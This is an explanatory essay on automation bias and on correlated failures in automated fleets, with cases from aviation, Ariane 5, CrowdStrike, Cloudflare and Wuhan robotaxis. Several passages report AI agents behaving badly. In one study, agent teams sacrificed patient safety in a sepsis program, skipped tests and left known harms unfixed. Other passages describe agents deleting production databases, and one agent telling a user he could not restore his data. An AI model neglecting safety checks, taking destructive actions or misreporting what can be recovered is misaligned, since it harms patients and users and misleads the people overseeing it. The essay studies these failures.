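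The crash of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009, which killed all 228 people on board, is the best-known example. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Scharre notes that they recognised the loss of the airspeed readings within 11 seconds, when the aircraft was flying normally and there was no emergency. The pilot flying then pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilots never mentioned it.

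FlightGlobal reported that the French investigators blamed the pilots' surprise at the disconnection, made worse by a lack of training in handling the aircraft at high altitude. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a think-tank report by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), adds that the cockpit produced so many alerts that the pilots could hardly recognise what was happening. Knight's staff had too few alarms, but the pilots' experience makes it doubtful that simply adding more would help.

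Even a supervisor who understands the situation may decide wrongly. Kahn and her co-authors distinguish two forms of automation bias: failing to act because the machine gave no warning, and following its wrong advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* instead separates people who don't look at contrary evidence within easy reach from people who know of it and follow the machine anyway. A better display might help the first group, but the second group already has the information.

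Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems with similar functions, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both can fire without human approval, though a person can halt them. The Army made automatic firing the default for Patriot and trained its crews largely through rote drills. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people in allied aircraft. In some of these incidents, a person approved the shot while the system was in a mode that required human confirmation.

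The Navy took the opposite approach. Several qualified sailors identified each aircraft, and their training manuals warned them that the equipment might be wrong. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The crew reported a military aircraft that was descending, although the ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing.

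These accidents, spread over several decades, are too few to establish which policy is safer, but they are evidence against the idea that making operators more suspicious would solve the problem. A supervisor has to decide when to trust the machine and when to overrule it, and under stress may have no way to tell whether it is right.

### Acting

The last step requires skill and a working control. Bainbridge pointed out that manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may operate it like a beginner. Yet operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest. AVweb's *Automation Erodes Pilot Skills* describes preliminary results from a US Federal Aviation Administration study, in which reliance on automation may have contributed to about 60 per cent of the accidents reviewed. Flying has nonetheless become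 much safer with automation, and the study's sample doesn't include the accidents that autopilots prevented.

A machine can be hard to correct even if it has no aim of its own. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) revives a 1950s warning about literal-minded machines, which can't tell whether their model of the world matches the real one. Such a machine does what would be right in the situation it has calculated, but that action may be disastrous in the real one. The machine is "strong" if it has the authority to act by itself and "silent" if it gives people little sign of what it is doing.

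Boeing's 737 MAX had an automated system called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing hadn't properly explained MCAS to pilots, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In the second crash, the sensor was wrong, and the crew cut the electric power that MCAS used to move the tail. At that speed they couldn't turn the manual wheel for moving the tail, so they restored the power to use the electric controls, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

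### Agents that leave the checking to each other

AI agents could check one another's work to compensate for inattentive people, since agents don't get bored, but they may still neglect the job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager agent divided a programming task among eight coder agents. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model.

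In one task the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treating enough patients to catch 95 per cent of cases would cost at least about $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

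Teams generally sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. But in a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A firm therefore can't infer how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on other work.

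Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to do less because someone else might act. Social psychologists have studied this tendency in bystanders at emergencies since the 1960s. The agents in a team kept to their own parts of the program. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem when they did discover it. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the single agent's advantage in the sepsis task fell from an average of 24 percentage points across models to 4.

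This kind of adjustment can't prove what caused the gap. The researchers also used another Claude model to label the behaviours. In the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one of the five models. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

The remedies that failed resemble what many offices would try first. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, neither telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety nor requiring coders to report concerns to the manager closed the gap. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements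 before dividing the work. But in the news task, even this only partly closed the gap for one model.

### Limits, halts, stop controls and practice

The surest way to stop a failing system sooner is to make the stop automatic. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. At that morning's average pace, Knight's position would have passed $2 million in about a second. A limit that cut off the orders automatically could have kept the loss trivial without anyone at Knight having to act.

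But a limit works only on what it measures. Knight's limits on positions didn't count outstanding orders, and its cap on prices didn't apply to the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened. A limit on spending or on the number of commands per minute would not have saved PocketOS's database, which its agent deleted with one command. Limits on individual agents also add up. If 5,000 agents may each spend $1,000 an hour, together they can waste $5 million an hour without any of them exceeding its limit.

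An automatic halt can respond to strange behaviour as well as to totals. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale took the order to mean that brokers should have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

A trading halt can easily be set to respond to the wrong sign. The SEC counted 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than ten per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. A halt triggered by price moves of that size would probably have missed most of the 154 stocks involved. Safeguards can also malfunction. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises work by Rayo and colleagues, who re-analysed 18 aviation incidents and accidents and found that automatic protections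 sometimes failed and made the crew's job harder, for instance through false alerts that could prompt the wrong action.

Some systems can't be stopped safely. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying. Air France 447's autopilot in effect shut down automatically when its readings became inconsistent, leaving the crew with an aircraft they weren't ready to fly. Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that unfold within seconds. She argued that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

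A stop control operated by a person should work without the system that has failed. The Ethiopian Airlines crew in the second 737 MAX crash didn't have one, because restoring the power they needed to recover also restarted MCAS. Operators also need information that doesn't depend on the failed system. After an AI agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, it told him that he couldn't restore it, and for a while he believed this. Bainbridge reports a suggestion that the most important control-room displays be wired directly to the plant, with software providing only the finer detail.

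Even an independent switch doesn't help if people are afraid to use it. Knight could have disconnected its router from the market, but it had not told its technicians when to do so. Disconnecting would have had an immediate and obvious cost, while each new attempt at a repair might have solved the problem within a minute. Firms can make the decision easier by agreeing beforehand when to shut a system down and who may do it. But a shutdown can't reverse a payment that has cleared or recall a Harpy that is out of contact.

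People also need to be able to carry on once the machine is off. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't feasible. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than fixed responses. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. Managers are unlikely to find that persuasive after several years without a failure. Even well-practised staff can't always match the machine's capacity. Knight's router alone handled about one per cent of all trading in US-listed shares, far more than its staff could have sent out by hand.

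## Why identical copies fail together

Suppose a company runs 10,000 machines, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking down each day. If they break down independently, about 10 will do so on an average day, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 3. A day with more than 30 breakdowns would occur less than once in 30,000 years, so a crew that can repair 30 machines a day will almost never fall behind.

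Now suppose every breakdown has the same cause, such as a defect in the program that all the machines run. On one day in 1,000, all 10,000 machines fail, and the same crew needs 333 days to repair them. On the other days nothing fails. The average is still 10 failures a day, but the standard deviation is about 316.

### The beta factor

Most real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. Engineers in nuclear and industrial safety describe where with the *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. If a component fails with probability Q and the beta factor is β, then

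common-cause failures = β × Q

independent failures = (1 − β) × Q

The simplest version of the model assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group. With a beta of 10 per cent, each of the 10,000 machines has a 0.09 per cent chance per day of failing alone and a 0.01 per cent chance of failing with all the others. The whole fleet therefore fails about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years.

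| | Independent | Beta of 10 per cent | Fully shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 100 | 316 |
| Failures on an ordinary day | About 10 | About 9 | None |
| Whole fleet fails | Never in practice | Once in 27 years | Once in 2.7 years |

Even a beta this small removes most of the benefit of a backup. A machine and its backup would both fail on the same day about once in a million days if their failures were independent, but about once in 10,000 days with a beta of 10 per cent. A third or fourth identical machine hardly helps, because the common cause disables those as well.

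A common cause is also easy to miss. Someone who watched this fleet for five years would record more than 16,000 ordinary breakdowns, but would have an 83 per cent chance of never seeing the whole fleet fail. In that case, their records would look just like those of a fleet with a beta of zero.

### Where the numbers come from

Engineers estimate these factors for hardware by counting past failures. Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of common-cause failures at American nuclear plants for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Analysts use it to work out how often a failure disables exactly two components of a group, exactly three, and so on, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. These rates depend heavily on the component and the cause. For one type of failure in motor-driven pumps, about 1.1 per cent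 of failures disable two pumps together, but the figure rises to 3.5 per cent for failures caused by the pumps' environment, such as heat or debris.

The plants' safety record is making this harder. The database contains 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, two of them complete failures. Ma and colleagues expect that analysts may need a new method because there will be too few failures to count.

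Software has even fewer recorded failures to count, so Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) used an expert checklist instead in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*. An assessor grades a system on eight points, including how much the redundant programs differ, how well people have tested them and how similar their inputs are. The weighted grades add up to the beta. The hardware version of the checklist can't produce a beta above 0.3. Shorthill and colleagues expected identical programs to share most of their failures, so they set the software scale to run from 0.001 to 0.999.

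They tried the method on eight identical processors that determine whether a nuclear reactor should shut down. The beta for a failure of all eight was 0.045 for hardware and 0.429 for software. The software figure is below 1, even though all eight run the same program, because the processors work in four pairs and each pair has its own sensors. A reading that triggers a defect in one pair may never reach the others. Both processors in a pair receive the same readings, however, and failures of a whole pair account for another 0.568. In this model, only 0.3 per cent of software failures are confined to a single processor.

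These figures are less precise than they look. If the assessor had given the system a middling grade instead of the worst one for "understanding", one of the eight points, the beta would have dropped from 0.429 to 0.352. The result also can't confirm that identical programs share most of their failures, because Shorthill and colleagues built that expectation into the scale. In fiscal year 2024, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the Idaho laboratory to study whether operating records could provide estimates for digital control systems, but the study was still unfinished in July 2026.

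NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods can't show that a program is reliable enough to trust with lives. The required failure rates are so low that nobody could run the program for long enough to measure them.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's movements and the direction it is pointing. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the main computer could switch over immediately if the first failed. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two had identical hardware and software.

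The fault was in a routine that aligned the units before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds. Engineers had designed it that way more than ten years earlier so that crews could quickly restart an Ariane 4 countdown after a late hold. Crews used the feature once, in 1989.

The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number never came close to that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit about 37 seconds into the sequence.

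Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these values either couldn't get too large or had a wide margin of safety. That reasoning was wrong for the horizontal-speed variable, and apparently nobody had checked it against trajectory data.

When the conversion failed, the active unit reported an error and shut down, as its specification required. Shutting down makes sense after a random hardware fault, because a working backup can take over. But the backup had been doing the same calculation on the same movements and had shut down about 0.05 seconds earlier. The active unit's last message contained diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened,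 and the force of the air broke the rocket apart.

Neither unit was physically broken. The backup would have helped if a gyroscope had failed, but ten more backups with the same software would have shut down too. The Inquiry Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error, and that engineers assume software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

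A test with Ariane 5's planned trajectory would have exposed the fault. Nobody ran one on the reference systems, partly because the project's partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the specification. They trusted software that had worked well on Ariane 4, but it had flown only at the speeds Ariane 4 reached.

### Separately written programs

An obvious remedy is to have different people write the backup's software. In *N-version programming*, which computer scientists proposed in the 1970s, several teams each write a program to the same specification without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. If each version fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are independent, two given versions will fail together only once in a million runs.

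Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Every version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further test cases and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

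Of the 27 versions, 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, and six of those never failed. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog The Shape of Code. It happened 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations more than expected, so chance can't explain the excess. In two of those cases, eight versions failed together.

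The students probably didn't copy each other, because versions from the two universities failed together too. They had made the same mistakes separately. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others remembered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a version that shared several faults with other students' versions.

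About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may catch the slips unique to one person but miss the subtle errors that many people make. If so, careful testing could make each program more reliable while increasing the proportion of its remaining faults that it shares with other programs.

The experiment covered a single problem, and no version was longer than about 1,000 lines. Students may also make more mistakes than professionals. The Shape of Code points out that later studies with human programmers found much lower error rates. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper warned only that several versions may be less reliable together than independence predicts. It did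 not claim that the method is useless.

### Why independent work doesn't give independent failures

A year earlier, two NASA researchers had shown mathematically why programmers who never speak to each other should still be expected to fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave each input a number, θ, for the proportion of programmers whose program would get it wrong. This can be read as the input's difficulty. If two programmers are picked at random, the chance that both their programs fail on a particular input is θ × θ. Averaged over all the inputs the programs might receive, this gives

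P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the risk if failures were independent. The second is the extra risk added because some inputs are harder than others, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

For example, suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on nothing else. Each version then fails on 0.1 per cent of all inputs, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on the same input once in a million. But both fail on one in 100 of the hard inputs, which is one in 10,000 of all inputs, or 100 times the rate for independent failures.

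Running two different versions is still better than running the same program twice, which would fail on both machines once in 1,000 inputs. The second version makes a joint failure ten times rarer, but a buyer who assumed the versions failed independently would have expected it to be a thousand times rarer.

Eckhardt and Lee showed that adding versions to the vote makes a wrong result less likely on inputs that fewer than half of programmers would get wrong, but more likely on inputs that more than half would get wrong. In one of their invented examples, each version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the designers want the vote to fail less than once in a billion. They would need 17 versions, but a calculation that assumed the versions failed independently would give five.

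The same mathematics applies to copies of a single AI model that choose their words partly at random. If the model gets a question wrong one time in ten, a majority vote of three copies is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. If it gets a question wrong nine times in ten, the vote is wrong 97.2 per cent of the time. A firm that asks the same model three times will therefore correct many occasional errors, but on questions the model usually gets wrong, the vote will make the wrong answer look better supported.

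Different programs can also be useful without a vote, if there is a safe way to stop. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, which used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on its wings. If the programs disagreed by too much, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely by other means. Swedish railways used a similar pair to control signals, which turned red when the programs disagreed. Neither system had to determine which program was right. But a comparison can't catch a mistake if both programs give the same wrong answer.

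Cost used to be the main practical objection to N-version programming, since five versions cost about five times as much as one. AI coding agents have made extra versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 23 AI models, five coding tools and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

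These programs also tended to fail together. In a million test cases, two or more failed on the same case 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many contained the same geometry mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification needed the smallest circle that contains them, which can be a different circle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by several companies' tools. Language models share errors in other kinds of work too.

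Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed 387 times in the million cases, while the average group of three, taking a majority vote, failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. Most of the benefit came from outvoting the few very bad programs, and voting could do little about a mistake that many programs shared. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, so anyone who could identify one of those would not have needed a vote. But all 48 had passed the acceptance tests, and a firm usually can't tell which of its programs is flawless.

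### The case for running the same program

Most organisations nevertheless have good reasons to run the same program everywhere. Suppose a program has a defect that appears once in 10 million hours of use. A fleet of 10,000 machines reaches that total in about six weeks. One machine fails, the developers find the defect, and a single update repairs the other 9,999 before the defect affects most of them. If the company instead ran ten different programs on 1,000 machines each, a similar defect in any one of them would take more than a year to appear. The developers would also have ten programs to test and repair.

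The first failure can warn other users only if the defect shows up on one machine at a time. A defect triggered by an unusual combination of a user's files will probably do so. But if the trigger is a particular date, or a message that every machine receives, all the machines fail at once. A single update channel can also spread a new fault as fast as a repair, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

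The benefit of running different programs depends on what the surviving machines can do. Suppose the company splits its 10,000 machines into two halves with different programs, each with a beta of 10 per cent. One half or the other will fail about every 14 years, whereas the whole fleet used to fail about every 27. The average number of machlines lost per year is the same. If each stopped machine does the same harm, the company has gained nothing and has to maintain two programs. But if either half can handle the urgent work alone, the company has removed most of the danger. If the two programs' faults were completely independent, both halves would fail on the same day only about once in 270,000 years. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that this is too optimistic, but even a small fraction of that time would be much longer than 27 years.

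### The dispute over Microsoft

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity*, a report for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, that Microsoft's dominance of operating systems was a security risk. They compared a software monoculture to one in farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole crop, and recommended that governments intervene. Dan Geer, the lead author, lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @stake. According to the European digital rights group EDRi, the company said that he had not obtained its approval to release the report and that it disagreed with the report's views.

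Others thought the money would be better spent on looking after uniform systems properly. Florian Weimer (2003), writing on the security mailing list Full Disclosure, agreed that diversity was good but pointed to its staff costs. He wrote that most companies with uniform systems had no countermeasures at all, and that many had done nothing about the recent waves of malicious software although they had plenty of options.

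Weimer's advice is right for most individual companies, and for defects with a known fix. A company that promptly updates 1,000 identical computers will usually be safer than one that runs three different systems but has the staff to maintain only one. Running several systems can even make a break-in easier, because an intruder who needs access to only one computer has more programs to search for a flaw.

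Geer and his co-authors were right about undiscovered flaws that can be triggered on everyone's computers. The danger is greatest with an attacker, who can look for an input that defeats a program and then send that input to every computer running the program. A hundred well-managed companies with the same operating system would all be exposed on the same day. No single company can do much about this, because switching to another system protects its own computers but hardly changes how many others are vulnerable. This is the best argument for involving governments, though it doesn't show that a government could create useful diversity at an acceptable cost.

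Developers can add some diversity without writing a second program. In March 2006 Microsoft announced that it would scramble code in its next operating system, Windows Vista, to make it more resistant to viruses and worms. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that Geer saw "total vindication" in the company's direction. This scrambling places parts of the same program at different memory locations on each computer, so an attack that relies on finding something at a fixed location will usually fail. It does not fix mistakes in the program's logic. If the Ariane engineers had scrambled the code in the two reference systems, both would still have tried to fit the same number into 16 bits.

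## How one fault reaches a whole fleet

A whole fleet fails at once only if something sets off a shared fault on all the machines at about the same time. A supplier may send them all a bad update, or a service they all depend on may stop. They may all meet the same unusual event and respond to it in the same way. If the machines exchange messages, a fault can also pass from one to the next. These causes call for different defences. For example, trying an update on a few machines first may catch a bad file, but it can't prevent a power cut.

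### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, which watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts early so it can catch malicious software that loads before ordinary programs do. A fault in that part can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. It released new versions of the program in stages, first on its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent small files that Falcon used to detect new attack techniques. CrowdStrike treated these files as configuration data rather than code and didn't release them in stages.

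CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to version 7.11 of Falcon, released in February 2024, which added a feature for detecting attacks that misuse "named pipes", channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20. If a file made Falcon check the 21st, Falcon would read whatever lay beyond the end of the list in memory.

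None of CrowdStrike's tests made Falcon look up a value in the 21st field. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard there, which matches any value. The feature also passed a stress test on 5 March. CrowdStrike sent customers the first detection rule for it that day and three more in April. None of these rules used the 21st field, and they all worked. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), these successes were one reason the company trusted the next release.

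On Friday 19 July, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which looked for a specific value in the 21st field. An automated validator had approved that rule because the definition it checked against wrongly listed 21 fields. The next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe, Falcon tried to read the missing field and the computer crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, an average of about 109,000 a minute. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of those affected belonged to organisations that run critical services. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* (2024) noted that Emis Web, an IT system used by more than half of Britain's GP practices, went down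 that day. Macs, Linux computers and Windows computers that didn't connect during the 78 minutes were unaffected.

Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed. Someone had to start each one in safe mode, a stripped-down version of Windows, and delete the file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported that staff had to do this by hand unless they could automate it. At 15 minutes per computer, 8.5 million repairs would take over 2 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,000 people.

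Thousands of IT departments shared the job, so it went much faster than that. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97 per cent of its Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July, a shortfall within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so they make the recovery look somewhat quicker than it was. Even so, customers needed days to repair the damage, although CrowdStrike had withdrawn the faulty update little more than an hour after releasing it.

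AI played no part in the crash. CrowdStrike describes the rules as separate from Falcon's AI models, and the mistake was an ordinary one that counting the fields would have caught. The company has since added that count, a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list, and tests that put a specific value in every field. It also now releases the files in stages and lets customers choose when and where to install them. A similar failure had happened in 2010, when the antivirus firm McAfee sent out an update that deleted important Windows XP system files. McAfee's chief technology officer at the time was George Kurtz, who was running CrowdStrike in 2024.

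### An automatically generated file at Cloudflare

People wrote the faulty rule at CrowdStrike, but a program generated the file that caused an outage at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web traffic for other companies' sites. The program regenerates that file every few minutes.

One of Cloudflare's products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request to a website is to come from a bot. The model relies on a list of features, which are traits of a request that help it tell bots from people. A program regenerates this list from a database every five minutes, and Cloudflare copies it to every machine in its network. The company updates the list this often because attackers change their methods quickly.

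On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers were gradually changing the permissions on that database (Cloudflare, 2025). The query that produced the list didn't specify which set of tables to use. This hadn't mattered under the old permissions, which gave it access to only one set. The new permissions gave it access to a second set, which filled the list with duplicates. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software on Cloudflare's machines could accept at most 200. The new list exceeded that limit, so the software failed and visitors to customers' websites got error pages.

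Cloudflare rolled out the database change gradually but sent the file that depended on it to the whole network at once. The gradual rollout even made the fault harder to diagnose. The network received a good or bad version of the file depending on which part of the database the query ran on, so for a while the websites kept recovering and failing again. The engineers thought this looked like an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely on other companies' equipment, coincidentally went down too.

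The engineers stopped the bad lists at 14:24 UTC, almost three hours after customers' traffic first showed errors. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and everything worked again by 17:06. During the outage, most customers couldn't log in to the dashboard where they manage their Cloudflare services, because the login page depended on another Cloudflare product that had failed.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from one version of its traffic software to another at the time, and both versions received the bad list. The new version produced the error pages. The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots also blocked large numbers of real people. The two versions failed differently, but both failed because the fault was in the file they received. The old version's failure was arguably worse because it was less obvious than an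 error page, and a shop that was turning away customers could mistake the lost sales for a slow day.

Both companies were more careful with code than with data, although a fault in either can stop a machine. A firm that uses AI agents could easily do the same. It might spend weeks testing a new model, then take only an afternoon to rewrite the standing instructions that all its agents read.

### Robotaxis that stopped together

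A fleet can also fail without receiving a bad file. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police started receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) said that 100 or more cars were affected. The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some were stuck for nearly two hours.

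One of them, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of a ring road. He said that nobody answered his calls to customer service and that after about half an hour a recorded voice in the car blamed a "network issue" (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). The police reported no injuries, though videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis.

The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", a term too vague to identify the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central systems than suffered a fault in their driving software, because so many stopped at once. By July, some writers were stating this as fact. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on a Chinese technology site about the hundred days since the breakdown, says that the cars lost their link to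 the cloud and followed a "minimal risk" rule that made them stop where they were. But The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported later that month that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause. A lost connection is probably the right explanation, since it fits the recorded message and the simultaneous stops, but it remains unconfirmed.

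The consequences reached companies whose cars were not involved. In April, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles, which kept operators from enlarging their fleets, starting new trials or moving into more cities. The Star's version of the story, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), describes a meeting at which three national agencies called for safety reviews in cities with robotaxis or pilot projects. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the account. Unnamed sources also said that permits gradually resumed after the review ended in late June. Baidu's cars were reportedly taking passengers in parts of Wuhan again by 3 August, about four months after the stoppage,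 according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

Something similar had already happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic signals across the city and robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, puts Waymo's fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars, not all of which necessarily stalled. The trigger is clear in this case, but neither Gioino nor Reuters explains why the cars couldn't cope with it. Some human drivers no doubt handled the dark signals badly too, but each had to decide separately how to cross a junction, whereas cars with the same software tend to respond alike.

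The same applies to AI agents that reach their model over the internet. If the company that runs the model has an outage, its customers' agents all stop together, even if each customer has set them up differently. A backup agent helps little if it uses the same company's servers.

### When stopping is not the safe choice

Engineers often design a machine to stop when it might not work properly. This is sensible for a single robotaxi on a quiet street, because stopping briefly delays the passenger and a few drivers. On an elevated ring road, however, the stopped car obstructs fast traffic and the passenger has no safe way to leave it.

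The rule also works less well when many cars follow it together. Suppose an operator has ten rescue crews in a city and each needs 20 minutes to reach and move a car. A crew can clear one stopped car in 20 minutes. With 100 stopped cars, the last passenger waits three hours and 20 minutes, and probably longer, since the cars also block the roads the crews need. Other people may have to move the cars. At a hearing in March 2026 about the San Francisco power cut, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, complained that police officers and other responders were having to move robotaxis. Gioino quotes her as saying that the responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles".

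Zhu argued that a car in trouble should pull over to the roadside rather than stop in a lane. China may soon require something like this. According to 凤凰网科技, a draft national standard completed in June 2026 would require self-driving systems to handle the situation with their own onboard equipment if the connection is unreliable or remote help fails.

This would be a clear improvement for a car that has only lost its connection. It could be the wrong response if the fault is in the car's driving software, because the same faulty software would have to steer across two lanes of traffic. The car may not be able to detect which fault it has. Even a good fallback can fail when a whole fleet uses it at once, since a stretch of roadside with room for two cars may not have room for 30. Testing the fallback on one car at a time won't reveal this problem.

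### Armed machines

Autonomous weapons that share a fault could do far more harm than stalled robotaxis, which do most of their harm by blocking the road. Scharre argued in 2016 that this makes autonomous weapons riskier than weapons that need a person's approval for each target, even if the autonomous ones make fewer mistakes on average.

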